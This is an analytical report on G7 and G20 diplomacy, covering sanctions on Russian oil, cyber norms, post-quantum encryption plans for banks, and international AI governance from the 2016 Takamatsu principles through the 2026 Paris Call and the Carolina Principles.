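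The members also disagreed about the level of the cap. In July 2025 the EU decided to set its limit at 15% below the average market price, according to Reuters' *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (2025). The United States refused to lower its own. When prices rose in 2026, the EU's formula was due to raise its cap to $58, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). The EU suspended the adjustment until July 2027 to prevent the increase.

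In February 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed returning to the 2022 plan to ban all shipping services for Russian crude. KSE Institute's *MSB Assessment* (2026) estimated that a broader ban that also covered refined products would cut Russia's oil exports by 1.4 million barrels a day, or 18%, in the second half of the year. But von der Leyen had said the ban would follow a G7 decision, and the Trump administration had no interest in one. Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, threatened to veto the ban unless the whole G7 agreed. The EU adopted it in principle in April but has not activated it.

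G7 co-ordination had strengthened the sanctions in 2022, but in this case it gave Greece and Malta a respectable reason not to act. They also had a reasonable argument that Chinese or Indian companies might take over the business.

Britain added its own gap in the sanctions in May 2026 by issuing an open-ended licence for imports of diesel and jet fuel refined abroad from Russian crude (Liboreiro, 2026). At Evian in June, the leaders promised to strengthen their sanctions on Russian oil and gas but did not settle the differences over the price cap or the services ban, according to S&P Global's *G7 leaders commit to tighten Russian oil, gas sanctions* (2026). Ukraine had by then become a smaller part of the summits. The leaders devoted 6,070 words to it in 2023 and 237 in 2025, according to Yudina's *G7 performance on Ukraine*.

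### The nuclear sentence at Bali

G20 leaders met in Bali on 15 and 16 November 2022, with Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, attending in place of President Vladimir Putin. During the first night a missile, probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences, killed two people in Poland. The G7 leaders held an emergency meeting with Spain, the Netherlands and the EU before rejoining the other leaders. The G20 was still a useful place to meet, but its Western members dealt with urgent security matters among themselves.

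The summit's declaration was more substantial than many diplomats had expected. The leaders wrote that "most members" strongly condemned the war, and added that there were other views. This let Russia accept a text that criticised it. They then agreed, without qualification, that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Putin had hinted at using nuclear weapons that September, so it was clear that he had prompted the sentence. But it named no country, and Russia could say that it applied equally to NATO.

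It is difficult to show that the sentence changed what Russia did. American officials had worried most that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if its troops were trapped around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, but Russia had withdrawn them days before the summit. President Xi Jinping of China had already spoken out against nuclear threats when the German chancellor visited Beijing on 4 November. In December, CIA director William Burns said that warnings from Xi and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi were having an effect on the Russians. By agreeing to the Bali text, India and China put the same position in writing, which probably made using a nuclear weapon slightly more damaging politically.

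It did not stop the threats. Russia announced in 2023 that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. Putin formally widened the conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons on 19 November 2024, while G20 leaders were meeting in Rio de Janeiro.

G20 leaders said less about the war in Ukraine in later declarations. At New Delhi in 2023 they repeated that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was inadmissible, but dropped the sentence about most members condemning the war. Their 2025 Johannesburg declaration mentioned Ukraine once, in a list of conflicts that also included Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

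### The pledge against commercial hacking

The G20 had also agreed on a rule against commercial hacking that divided its members in practice. At Antalya in November 2015, the leaders declared that no country should use hacking to steal trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The declaration extended to all G20 members a promise that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had made in nearly the same wording in Washington that September, after American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions.

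The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Government hackers who steal the design of a jet engine break the rule if they give it to a manufacturer at home, but not if they give it to the air force to learn the engine's weaknesses. A violation is very hard to prove because the victim sees the same theft in both cases and can only guess at its purpose.

The security company FireEye reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that successful intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful by the spring of 2016. The pledge cannot explain all of this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Antalya. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The remaining hackers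 may also have become better at hiding. CrowdStrike, another security company, said it had seen Chinese groups try to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the Washington agreement.

By late 2018 the American and British governments no longer believed that China was keeping its word. That December, the United States charged two men with working for Chinese intelligence in a hacking campaign that reached dozens of companies through the firms that managed their computer systems. Britain accused China of breaking its commitments, including the one it had made in the G20. China denied the accusations.

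The G20 pledge contributed little to the fall in intrusions, which began before the pledge and had stronger causes. The threat of American sanctions in 2015 may have prolonged the fall for a year or two. The pledge was more useful later, because Britain could accuse China of breaking a promise instead of just acting against British interests. American officials had used the missile guidelines in much the same way against an Italian supplier.

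### The Lucca declaration

The G7 foreign ministers went further at Lucca, Italy, in April 2017. Their declaration on state behaviour in cyberspace repeated the Antalya pledge and several norms accepted in 2015 by a UN group of experts, which included Russian and Chinese members. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies.

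The ministers also held that a state may answer an unlawful cyber operation against it with proportionate countermeasures, and that the worst attacks could justify self-defence. That June, the UN experts failed to agree on the same questions. Cuba objected openly that such language would turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and Russia and China reportedly had similar objections. The G7 could agree because it did not include these opponents, but its agreement did not bind any of the governments that most worried its members.

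Even the G7 members did not act together on the declaration. In the month the UN talks failed, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the shipping group Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and Canada publicly blamed the Russian military. France, Germany and Italy took no joint action until the EU imposed sanctions in July 2020. The ministers at Lucca had not said who would decide whether an attack was unlawful or how soon members should respond.

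### New encryption for banks

The G7's Cyber Expert Group works on the narrower problem of securing the financial system. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and the US Treasury and the Bank of England chair it jointly, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Releases Roadmap for Coordinating the Transition to Post-Quantum*. Since 2016 the group has published short guides on subjects such as ransomware and outside suppliers. In April 2024 it ran an exercise in which 23 authorities practised responding to a large cyberattack.

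In January 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group published *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a plan to replace the encryption that banks use. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the most widely used public-key methods, which let two computers exchange secrets without already sharing a key. Nobody is known to have built such a machine. But a thief can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once one exists, so a customer's records from 2026 could become readable in 2040.

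The roadmap has six phases. A bank first assigns responsibility for the work, then finds every system that depends on the old encryption, including its suppliers' systems. It decides which systems are most urgent, replaces their encryption, tests the new version and keeps monitoring it. The phases can overlap. The group suggests 2035 as a target for the whole sector and 2030–32 for the most critical systems.

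All of this is voluntary. The group writes that its statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", and most of its advice is about steps that banks may "consider". The G7's separate Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together national cyber agencies, was blunter in May 2026, saying that organisations "can no longer afford to delay" the change, though it set no date (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026)).

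The mild language may matter less here than it did at Lucca. A payment from Toronto to Frankfurt needs compatible encryption at both ends, so banks and regulators gain from moving at a similar pace. The United States helped lead this work while refusing to lower the oil price cap. The main difficulty is that many banks, especially small ones, buy their software from others and cannot replace its encryption themselves. The group can share information about who is falling behind, but national regulators will have to decide whether to make the dates compulsory.

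## The G7 and AI, 2016 to 2026

The G7's work on AI has been voluntary from the start. Japan raised the subject in April 2016, when the group's technology ministers met in Takamatsu. A computer program had beaten one of the world's best Go players the month before, and few governments had any policy on AI. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, proposed that the G7 develop principles for AI research and offered eight, including transparency, safety and human control. She wanted the principles to be non-binding so that they would not discourage research. The discussion continued partly at the OECD, whose members adopted AI principles in 2019.

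G7 leaders took up AI in June 2018 at Charlevoix, Canada. They endorsed a "common vision" of AI that puts people first, with general promises on research, privacy and help for workers whose jobs would change. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts 23 commitments on AI from that summit, the first G7 leaders had made. President Donald Trump withdrew his support for the summit's main communiqué after leaving, in a quarrel over tariffs, but the AI vision was a separate document. The leaders created no body to carry it out, so the result reached only the first of the four levels, agreed words.

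### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018 Canada and France proposed an expert panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They hoped to launch it through the G7 in 2019, but the Trump administration would not join. American officials feared that the panel would encourage heavy regulation and duplicate the work of the OECD, whose AI principles the United States had just accepted.

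The administration changed its mind in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, its chief technology officer, argued that democracies had to work together to counter China's use of AI. The founders had also made the plan less threatening by having the new body run practical projects and leave the principles to the OECD. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began work on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU. Like the Financial Action Task Force, it included countries outside the G7 from the start, among them India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea.

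Experts from universities, companies and civil society did most of the work of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), supported by centres in Montreal and Paris and a small secretariat at the OECD. They wrote reports on subjects such as climate change, data and the future of work. In 2023 one group argued that companies should not release a powerful text generator without a tool for detecting its output. The EU's AI Act, adopted the next year, required developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. This is the strongest evidence that GPAI influenced a law, but European legislators were already working on the subject and had many other advisers.

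GPAI never became the authority on AI that Canada and France had imagined. Its reports were not binding, and its work overlapped with the OECD's, much as the Americans had predicted. In July 2024 the members merged it with the OECD's AI work to form a partnership of 44 countries, which kept the GPAI name. The OECD has since planned better data on computing capacity and a policy toolkit for countries outside the partnership. At Evian in 2026, Macron described GPAI as "an initial structure" and said that governments now had to go further. GPAI had reached the second level, a body with a mandate and some staff, but it is hard to name a government that changed its rules because of it.

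### The eleven Hiroshima principles

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the G7 a more urgent reason to act. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders asked their ministers to discuss generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. On 30 October the leaders published the resulting eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct, which explains how developers of the most advanced systems should apply each principle.

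| Principle | What a developer should do under the code |
|---|---|
| 1. Risks before release | Test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using outside as well as internal testers |
| 2. Problems after release | Watch for misuse and weaknesses, and make it easy for others to report them |
| 3. Public information | Publish a report on each important new system, including its limits and unsuitable uses |
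| 4. Shared information | Tell other developers, governments and researchers about incidents and risks |
| 5. Internal rules | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk and protecting privacy |
| 6. Security | Protect the system against theft, including by employees |
| 7. Labelling | Where technically possible, use watermarks or similar tools to identify AI-generated content |
| 8. Research | Invest in research on safety and on harm to society |
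| 9. Global problems | Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education |
| 10. Standards | Help to write international technical standards, and use them |
| 11. Data | Check the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Some of these principles are fairly demanding. Under the first, developers should consider whether a model could copy itself or train other models, a risk that few governments were discussing in 2023. Under the sixth, they should protect a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The ninth, however, is so broad that almost any company could claim to follow it.

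The code sets no threshold at which a developer should hold back a dangerous model. If a company's tests show that its new model gives useful help to someone designing a pathogen, the company should reduce the risk, but it decides for itself how far to reduce it and whether to sell the model. The leaders also left each government free to apply the principles in its own way. The governments would probably not have agreed on a text otherwise, because the EU was about to pass a binding law while Japan and the United States preferred voluntary rules.

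Leading American developers had already made many of the promises to the White House in July 2023, including to arrange outside testing, protect model weights and work on watermarks. The G7 spread similar expectations to companies elsewhere, above all in Japan, whose government included the principles in its guidelines for business in April 2024. Those guidelines are also voluntary, so including the principles counts only weakly as a change in national rules.

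Japan also sought support outside the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, Laos and most of Europe among the members, but not China. The group gives the principles wider support than seven rich countries could alone. But the G7 had finished writing them before the group existed, and a government can join without changing a law or asking any company to report.

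### What companies tell the OECD

In March 2024, G7 technology ministers meeting under Italy's presidency asked the OECD for ways to "monitor the voluntary application" of the Hiroshima AI code of conduct, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD designed a public questionnaire. It tested a draft with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and opened the final version in February 2025.

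The first companies to promise a report included six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and four Japanese ones (Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank). The OECD published the first 19 reports that spring (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the think tank Brookings, lists the organisations that reported in 2025 and the length of each report. Amazon's report was 23 pages long, Hitachi's was 18, and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, was 10.

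In their reports, the companies describe how they identify risks, secure their systems, inform the public, deal with incidents and label AI-generated content. They also describe their safety research and any work in areas such as health. Perset and Fialho Esposito studied 20 of the reports for the OECD. The organisations that submitted them ranged from makers of large models to small firms that build products on other companies' models, so two answers to the same question could describe very different work.

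The OECD checks very little of what developers submit. If a developer writes that outside experts test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and links to its safety policy, OECD staff confirm only that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the link works. They do not ask who the experts were, how long they had with the model or what happened when they found a problem. The OECD states that it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A company that completes the questionnaire can appear under the Hiroshima brand on the OECD's website, but the OECD warns that this is neither an endorsement nor proof that the company follows the code.

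The Financial Action Task Force also began with voluntary recommendations, but it sends reviewers to check whether governments follow them. The G7 does not review companies that report to the OECD on their safety tests. A company that misleads the OECD about those tests risks embarrassment if a journalist or former employee exposes it, and perhaps trouble under consumer law.

The reports can still be useful. A hospital choosing between two suppliers can see whether each has a procedure for reporting incidents, and a company may discover gaps in its practice when several departments have to answer the same questions. But few people seem to use them. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research centre at a Mexican university, counted 24 reports by late 2025 and said that roughly half of those involved in AI knew of the framework, though not in depth. It proposed clearer questions and a search tool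 to make the reports easier to compare, and more information about audits to help readers tell what a company does from what it intends to do.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD opened a simpler second version of the questionnaire, designed mainly to attract smaller companies (OECD (2026)). The OECD said more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, about twice the number of reports in 2025. Those companies still had to submit their reports, and the OECD set 1 September as the cut-off for its next review. Thirty more reports from companies that use AI for tasks such as sorting invoices would raise participation considerably, but governments would learn almost nothing from them about the most dangerous models.

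The Hiroshima Process has done better than the Charlevoix vision. It produced an agreed text and gave an existing organisation a continuing task. Some firms also began publishing information that they had not published before, in a common format. This was a small change for the largest developers, because they already issued long documents on the safety of their models. There is no good evidence that any company delayed a release or ran an extra test because of the code.

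### Kananaskis turns to adoption

When the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, their priority shifted to getting governments and small businesses to use AI, which was the main subject of their statement on AI for prosperity. They announced a competition to find AI tools for public services and a plan to help smaller companies adopt the technology. They also discussed the strain that data centres put on electricity grids.

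The tone had begun to change before the G7 summit. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, also wanted to put less emphasis on regulation. Canada could expect Trump's agreement on AI adoption.

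The number of commitments still rose. Scott counts a record 70 on digital technology at Kananaskis, just over two-thirds of them on AI. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter 2026) puts the digital share at 47% of all the leaders' commitments there. These totals don't show how far members keep their commitments, which compliance scores measure only in part. They also hide a change in subject, because a commitment to help small businesses use AI counts as much as one to test a frontier model, even though it places no obligations on the companies that build such models.

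Helping businesses adopt AI is a reasonable aim, but governments can pursue it on their own, so it is hard to see what the G7 added. Canada, Germany and Japan were all subsidising AI before the summit and would have had good reason to continue without it.

### The American order of 12 June

The next summit took place days after an American order showed how much the other members depended on American models. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). On 12 June the United States, citing national security, ordered the company to stop foreigners from using them.

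The order applied to people who were not American, wherever they were, so even a French engineer in Chicago could not use the models. Companies can usually tell which country a customer is in but rarely know their citizenship. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, as ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported.

American allies had worried for some time about a "kill switch", Washington's ability to cut off technology their economies relied on. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the order as confirming that fear. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that countries in this position were "extremely vulnerable". The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to Evian that the episode showed the need to "build out and diversify".

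In 1982 European companies could defy the American pipeline sanctions by shipping their turbines anyway. The allies had no similar option this time, because an American company ran the models on its own computers and could switch them off within hours.

### Company heads at the leaders' table

France had planned a working lunch on AI for 17 June, the last day of the Evian summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined the leaders, the first time that heads of AI companies had attended such a session. France also invited smaller developers: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Every G7 country had a company at the lunch, as did India. Bitter reads the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members did not want to depend on the United States.

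In *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei and Hassabis suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that Canada supported the idea. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wanted to extend his company's partnerships so that customers in every G7 country could own their models and data. Both plans would have suited the firms that proposed them. The leaders needed the companies' knowledge because few officials had seen a frontier model before its release, but the executives providing it had a great deal of money at stake.

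Diplomats had meanwhile begun to discuss an exemption from the ban that would let a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced American models. Delegates raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, on the first evening, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

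European governments mainly wanted the models for defence against hackers. Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in computer code, and security experts feared that criminals would use such a model to attack banks. With access, European banks could find and repair these flaws in their own software first, but none had it at the time. The EU also wanted to examine the model. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* pointed out that wider access could also strengthen G7 countries' defences against rivals such as China.

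The leaders announced no scheme at Evian, although Macron expected progress within weeks. The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lifting the ban greatly reduced the need for an exemption, and governments do not appear to have made public any result of the "trusted partners" scheme.

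The summit probably deserves little credit for the reversal. American customers had also lost access to the models, and Anthropic had every reason to press for their return. The allies' complaints may have helped, but the US government made the decision, and nothing agreed at Evian would stop it from issuing another such order. The episode probably changed behaviour more than the summit did, because it gave other governments a strong reason to pay for their own models. Canada had already announced a plan that month to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

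### What Evian agreed on

The leaders agreed on wording that promised closer co-operation on AI's risks and opportunities, B.T. reported. Bitter quotes two more specific passages. In one, the leaders supported "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. In the other, they turned to the Cyber Expert Group, which already advised banks, to improve the exchange of information about frontier models "as appropriate". They also wanted more discussion between their cybersecurity agencies.

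The second promise is easier to carry out, because the Cyber Expert Group exists and its members already trust one another. If the Bank of England learns that a new model can break into a common payment system, it knows whom to tell in Ottawa and Tokyo. Impartial evaluation is harder because an evaluator needs access to the model before release, and the leaders did not say who would test it, whether a company could refuse, or what would happen after a bad result.

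Neither passage was a separate document. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) lists the summit's nine statements and their 182 commitments. Critical minerals and development had the most commitments. None of the nine statements was mainly about AI, though one, with 14 commitments, concerned children's safety online. Before the summit, Scott had expected France to focus on AI safety and stronger international governance.

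France also gave up on a single communiqué, which the G7 had failed to produce at Kananaskis too. According to Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026), the organisers dropped the idea during the preparations to avoid drawing attention to differences between the United States and its allies, and Macron told reporters that he did not want the group to become a "6+1".

Issuing separate statements instead of a communiqué was a sensible way to keep Trump's signature on nine texts, but it also let the chair leave out subjects on which members disagreed. A sherpa drafting a communiqué has to address every major subject, and other governments notice a weak or missing paragraph more readily than a missing statement. On AI, the members disagreed about the most important question, which was who could use the strongest models.

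Macron said he hoped a number of democracies would form a "platform for discussion and cooperation" to set common standards for frontier models and share information about security threats. He said that the leaders had agreed on this and that ministers would complete the work in September. The platform would have given the G7 a working body, the second level of result. By November, however, France was seeking signatures from a different group of governments and companies.

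### The Paris Call

Macron held a meeting on AI at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, most of them by video. They included Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The meeting produced a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France still held the G7 presidency, but the declaration was not a G7 text.

The list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security is uncertain. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries, while *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine.

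| | Canada's list | The Netherlands' list |
|---|---|---|
| Countries on both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same |
| Countries on one list | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies on both lists | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | The same |
| Companies on one list | Sakana AI | None |

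The declaration was still open to new signatures, so countries may have joined after Canada published its list. But both governments describe their lists as showing who signed on 9 November. Two days later, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Japan's prime minister, Takaichi, who had brought AI to the G7 ten years earlier, had not signed. She told the meeting that international co-operation was essential and that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the British prime minister's part in the call but doesn't mention a signature. The safest count is six signatories, two of them in the G7.

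The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public collection. Governments promised safe channels for employees to report dangers. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut their models down, even during training or internal use.

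The shutdown promise goes further than the Hiroshima code, which mainly covered testing, security and disclosure, but it applies only to models within the developer's control. OpenAI can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models and cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged the related danger that users can strip the safeguards from such models, but did not agree on how to address it.

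Other passages are weaker. Developers promised to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with what they already do. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, which has little effect in countries without such standards. The signatories agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for serious incidents "would help". The G8's justice ministers were more concrete in 1997, when they told each government to name an official who would answer the telephone at night.

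The declaration sets no deadlines, including for the testing framework, the public collection and the first shared report, so no signatory can be called late. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked teeth, and notes that it also sets no common limits on risk. The wording also differs between versions. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results on "verification", a word that does not appear in that passage of the Canadian version.

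The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Hassabis had proposed common rules at Evian five months earlier, but Google, which owns his company, has made none of these promises. So far the Paris Call is only an agreed text. Neither Google, Meta nor any Chinese developer has committed to take part in the testing framework if the signatories build it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have, but they would still have to obey an American order like that of 12 June.

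## The G20 and AI, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019, at a meeting of G20 trade and digital ministers in Tsukuba, Japan, China endorsed a set of AI principles that the United States had also accepted. No earlier international text on AI had the support of both governments. China has never belonged to the G7 and did not sign the Paris Call. Britain, which takes the G20 chair after the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, now wants the group to agree on keeping frontier AI under human control.

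### The 2019 principles

The ministers attached the main text of the OECD's May 2019 recommendation on AI to their own statement as a non-binding annex. China does not belong to the OECD, so its officials probably found the text easier to accept as a G20 document.

Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* lists five principles. AI should benefit people widely, respect human values and treat people fairly, be open enough for people to understand its results, and work reliably and safely, and someone should be accountable for what it does. If a bank's software turns down a loan, for example, the customer should be able to learn in plain terms what the bank based the decision on, and to challenge it. AI systems should also pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse, but the ministers did not define an unreasonable risk or name anyone to judge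 it.

G20 governments were more willing to advise companies than to commit themselves. In the annex, the G20 (2019) "supports" the section on how those who build and use AI should behave, but only "takes note of" the section that recommends policies to governments, a phrase diplomats use when they do not want to endorse something. In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the digital ministers supported both sections, according to Eye of Riyadh, a Saudi news site. Each promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", which a government could do with a policy it already had. Together they also published examples of national policies.

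It is hard to find a rule that any government changed because of the G20 principles. A Chinese expert committee published its own AI principles on 17 June 2019, only eight days after the Tsukuba meeting, so it must have started work earlier. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system much as the OECD does, but European officials already worked with the OECD and did not need the G20 for that.

### The data dispute at Osaka

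G20 leaders met in Osaka three weeks after the ministers. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, sat between Presidents Trump and Xi and promoted "Data Free Flow with Trust", his plan for rules that let data cross borders. For example, if an Indonesian payments company kept its customers' records on a server in Singapore, free-flow rules would stop Indonesia from requiring a server at home. Common privacy and security standards would, in theory, protect the records.

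The EU, the United States, China and 21 other countries signed a declaration launching the "Osaka Track", according to New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. They hoped it would speed up talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO). India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign.

They objected partly to the forum. Nearly 80 WTO members had started those talks, and Palit (2019) notes that the three were not among them. WTO members normally make rules by consensus, and *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks* (Kanth 2019) describes the Osaka Track as an attempt to legitimise negotiations in a smaller group.

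The three also wanted to keep control of their data. In 2018 India had ordered payment companies to store Indian records only in India, and critics of free-flow rules feared the rules would stop poorer countries from building their own digital industries. Stuff, a South African technology magazine, reports that the three also had no chance to put their own interests into the text. Small European countries had made a similar complaint about the hijacking declaration in 1978.

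Palit thought India was making a mistake because other countries would now write the rules without it, but they did not. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its proposals on data flows from the WTO talks, and the text that negotiators published in July 2024 left the subject out. India lost little by refusing to sign, since even the American and Chinese signatures had achieved little.

All the members did accept a milder promise in the leaders' declaration, to encourage the "interoperability" of their data rules. The G20 Research Group's *2019 G20 Osaka Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave them an average score of +0.70 on this promise, with none below zero. The promise cannot have demanded much, since both the signatories and the refusers passed.

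### AI for development

Four developing countries then chaired the G20 in a row: Indonesia in 2022, India in 2023, Brazil in 2024 and South Africa in 2025. They treated AI mainly as a tool for development and paid much less attention to the dangers of the most capable models. *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. The documents from Indonesia's year include a passage on tourism chatbots that can switch to disaster response. Those from India's year cover AI in government decisions and in teaching, and those from Brazil's cover biased software in hiring and promotion.

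India's main project was digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that governments and companies can build on. These let a farmer prove her identity to a bank with a number and a fingerprint, open an account and receive a subsidy directly into it. The same systems can supply data for AI and deliver services that use it. At New Delhi the leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for building such systems.

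Brazil put more emphasis on inequality. In September 2024 the G20's digital ministers included AI for "inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction" among their subjects (G20, 2024). The concern is reasonable, because a country without data centres, engineers or much data in its own languages may have to buy AI designed abroad for other people's needs.

Turobov also found that the G20's passages on AI never used the language of races and rivalry, and concluded that members deliberately kept AI separate from their other disputes. The absence of this language is weak evidence of co-operation, because any member can object to a sentence that treats it as a rival, so a consensus text will rarely contain one. On 7 October 2022, five weeks before the Bali summit, the United States restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. Turobov acknowledged that the documents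 largely ignore who owns AI systems and who profits from them.

The Johannesburg declaration of November 2025 went further on development than any earlier G20 text, but the United States did not attend the summit. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the leaders called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI, trustworthy data governance, and help for countries that lack skills and equipment. The article describes this as a diplomatic triumph for the Global South and warns that the United States could become a "rule-taker".

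That seems unlikely. The declaration placed no duty on the American companies that build most of the leading models, and the United States took over the chair days later. In September 2026, G20 ministers acknowledged the group's "previous work on AI" but named only the 2019 principles. Their statement mentions neither inequality nor digital public infrastructure.

### The meeting in North Carolina

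The Trump administration had already cut the G20's working groups, and it tried to narrow the leaders' declaration. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick 2026) cites two anonymous delegates who said that at a sherpas' meeting in June the Americans had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender, and wanted to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". The delegates were clearly unhappy, but their account fits what happened to the AI agenda.

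Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, now head of the White House science office, hosted a separate ministerial meeting on technology at Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September. The speakers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

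Kratsios argued that governments should not treat every new technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem". Huang wanted them to "regulate practical and actual harm" instead of hypothetical harm. This is sensible advice for many uses of AI. For example, a medical regulator already knows how to test a device that reads scans. But the advice is poor for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the first actual harm could be an epidemic.

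The G20 ministers adopted a joint statement and a separate text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). In the principles, they aim to fund basic research, help new products reach the market, and rely on existing regulators where possible. They also want governments to consider the disadvantages of adopting a technology late, and to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address".

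The wording gives the Americans less than they asked for, though TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) presents the outcome as a diplomatic win for the Trump administration. A banking regulator can apply its existing rules to a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, but it has no authority over a developer about to release a model that can break into payment systems. Because existing law has this gap, a government could pass a frontier AI law, or create an agency to enforce it, and still follow the Carolina Principles.

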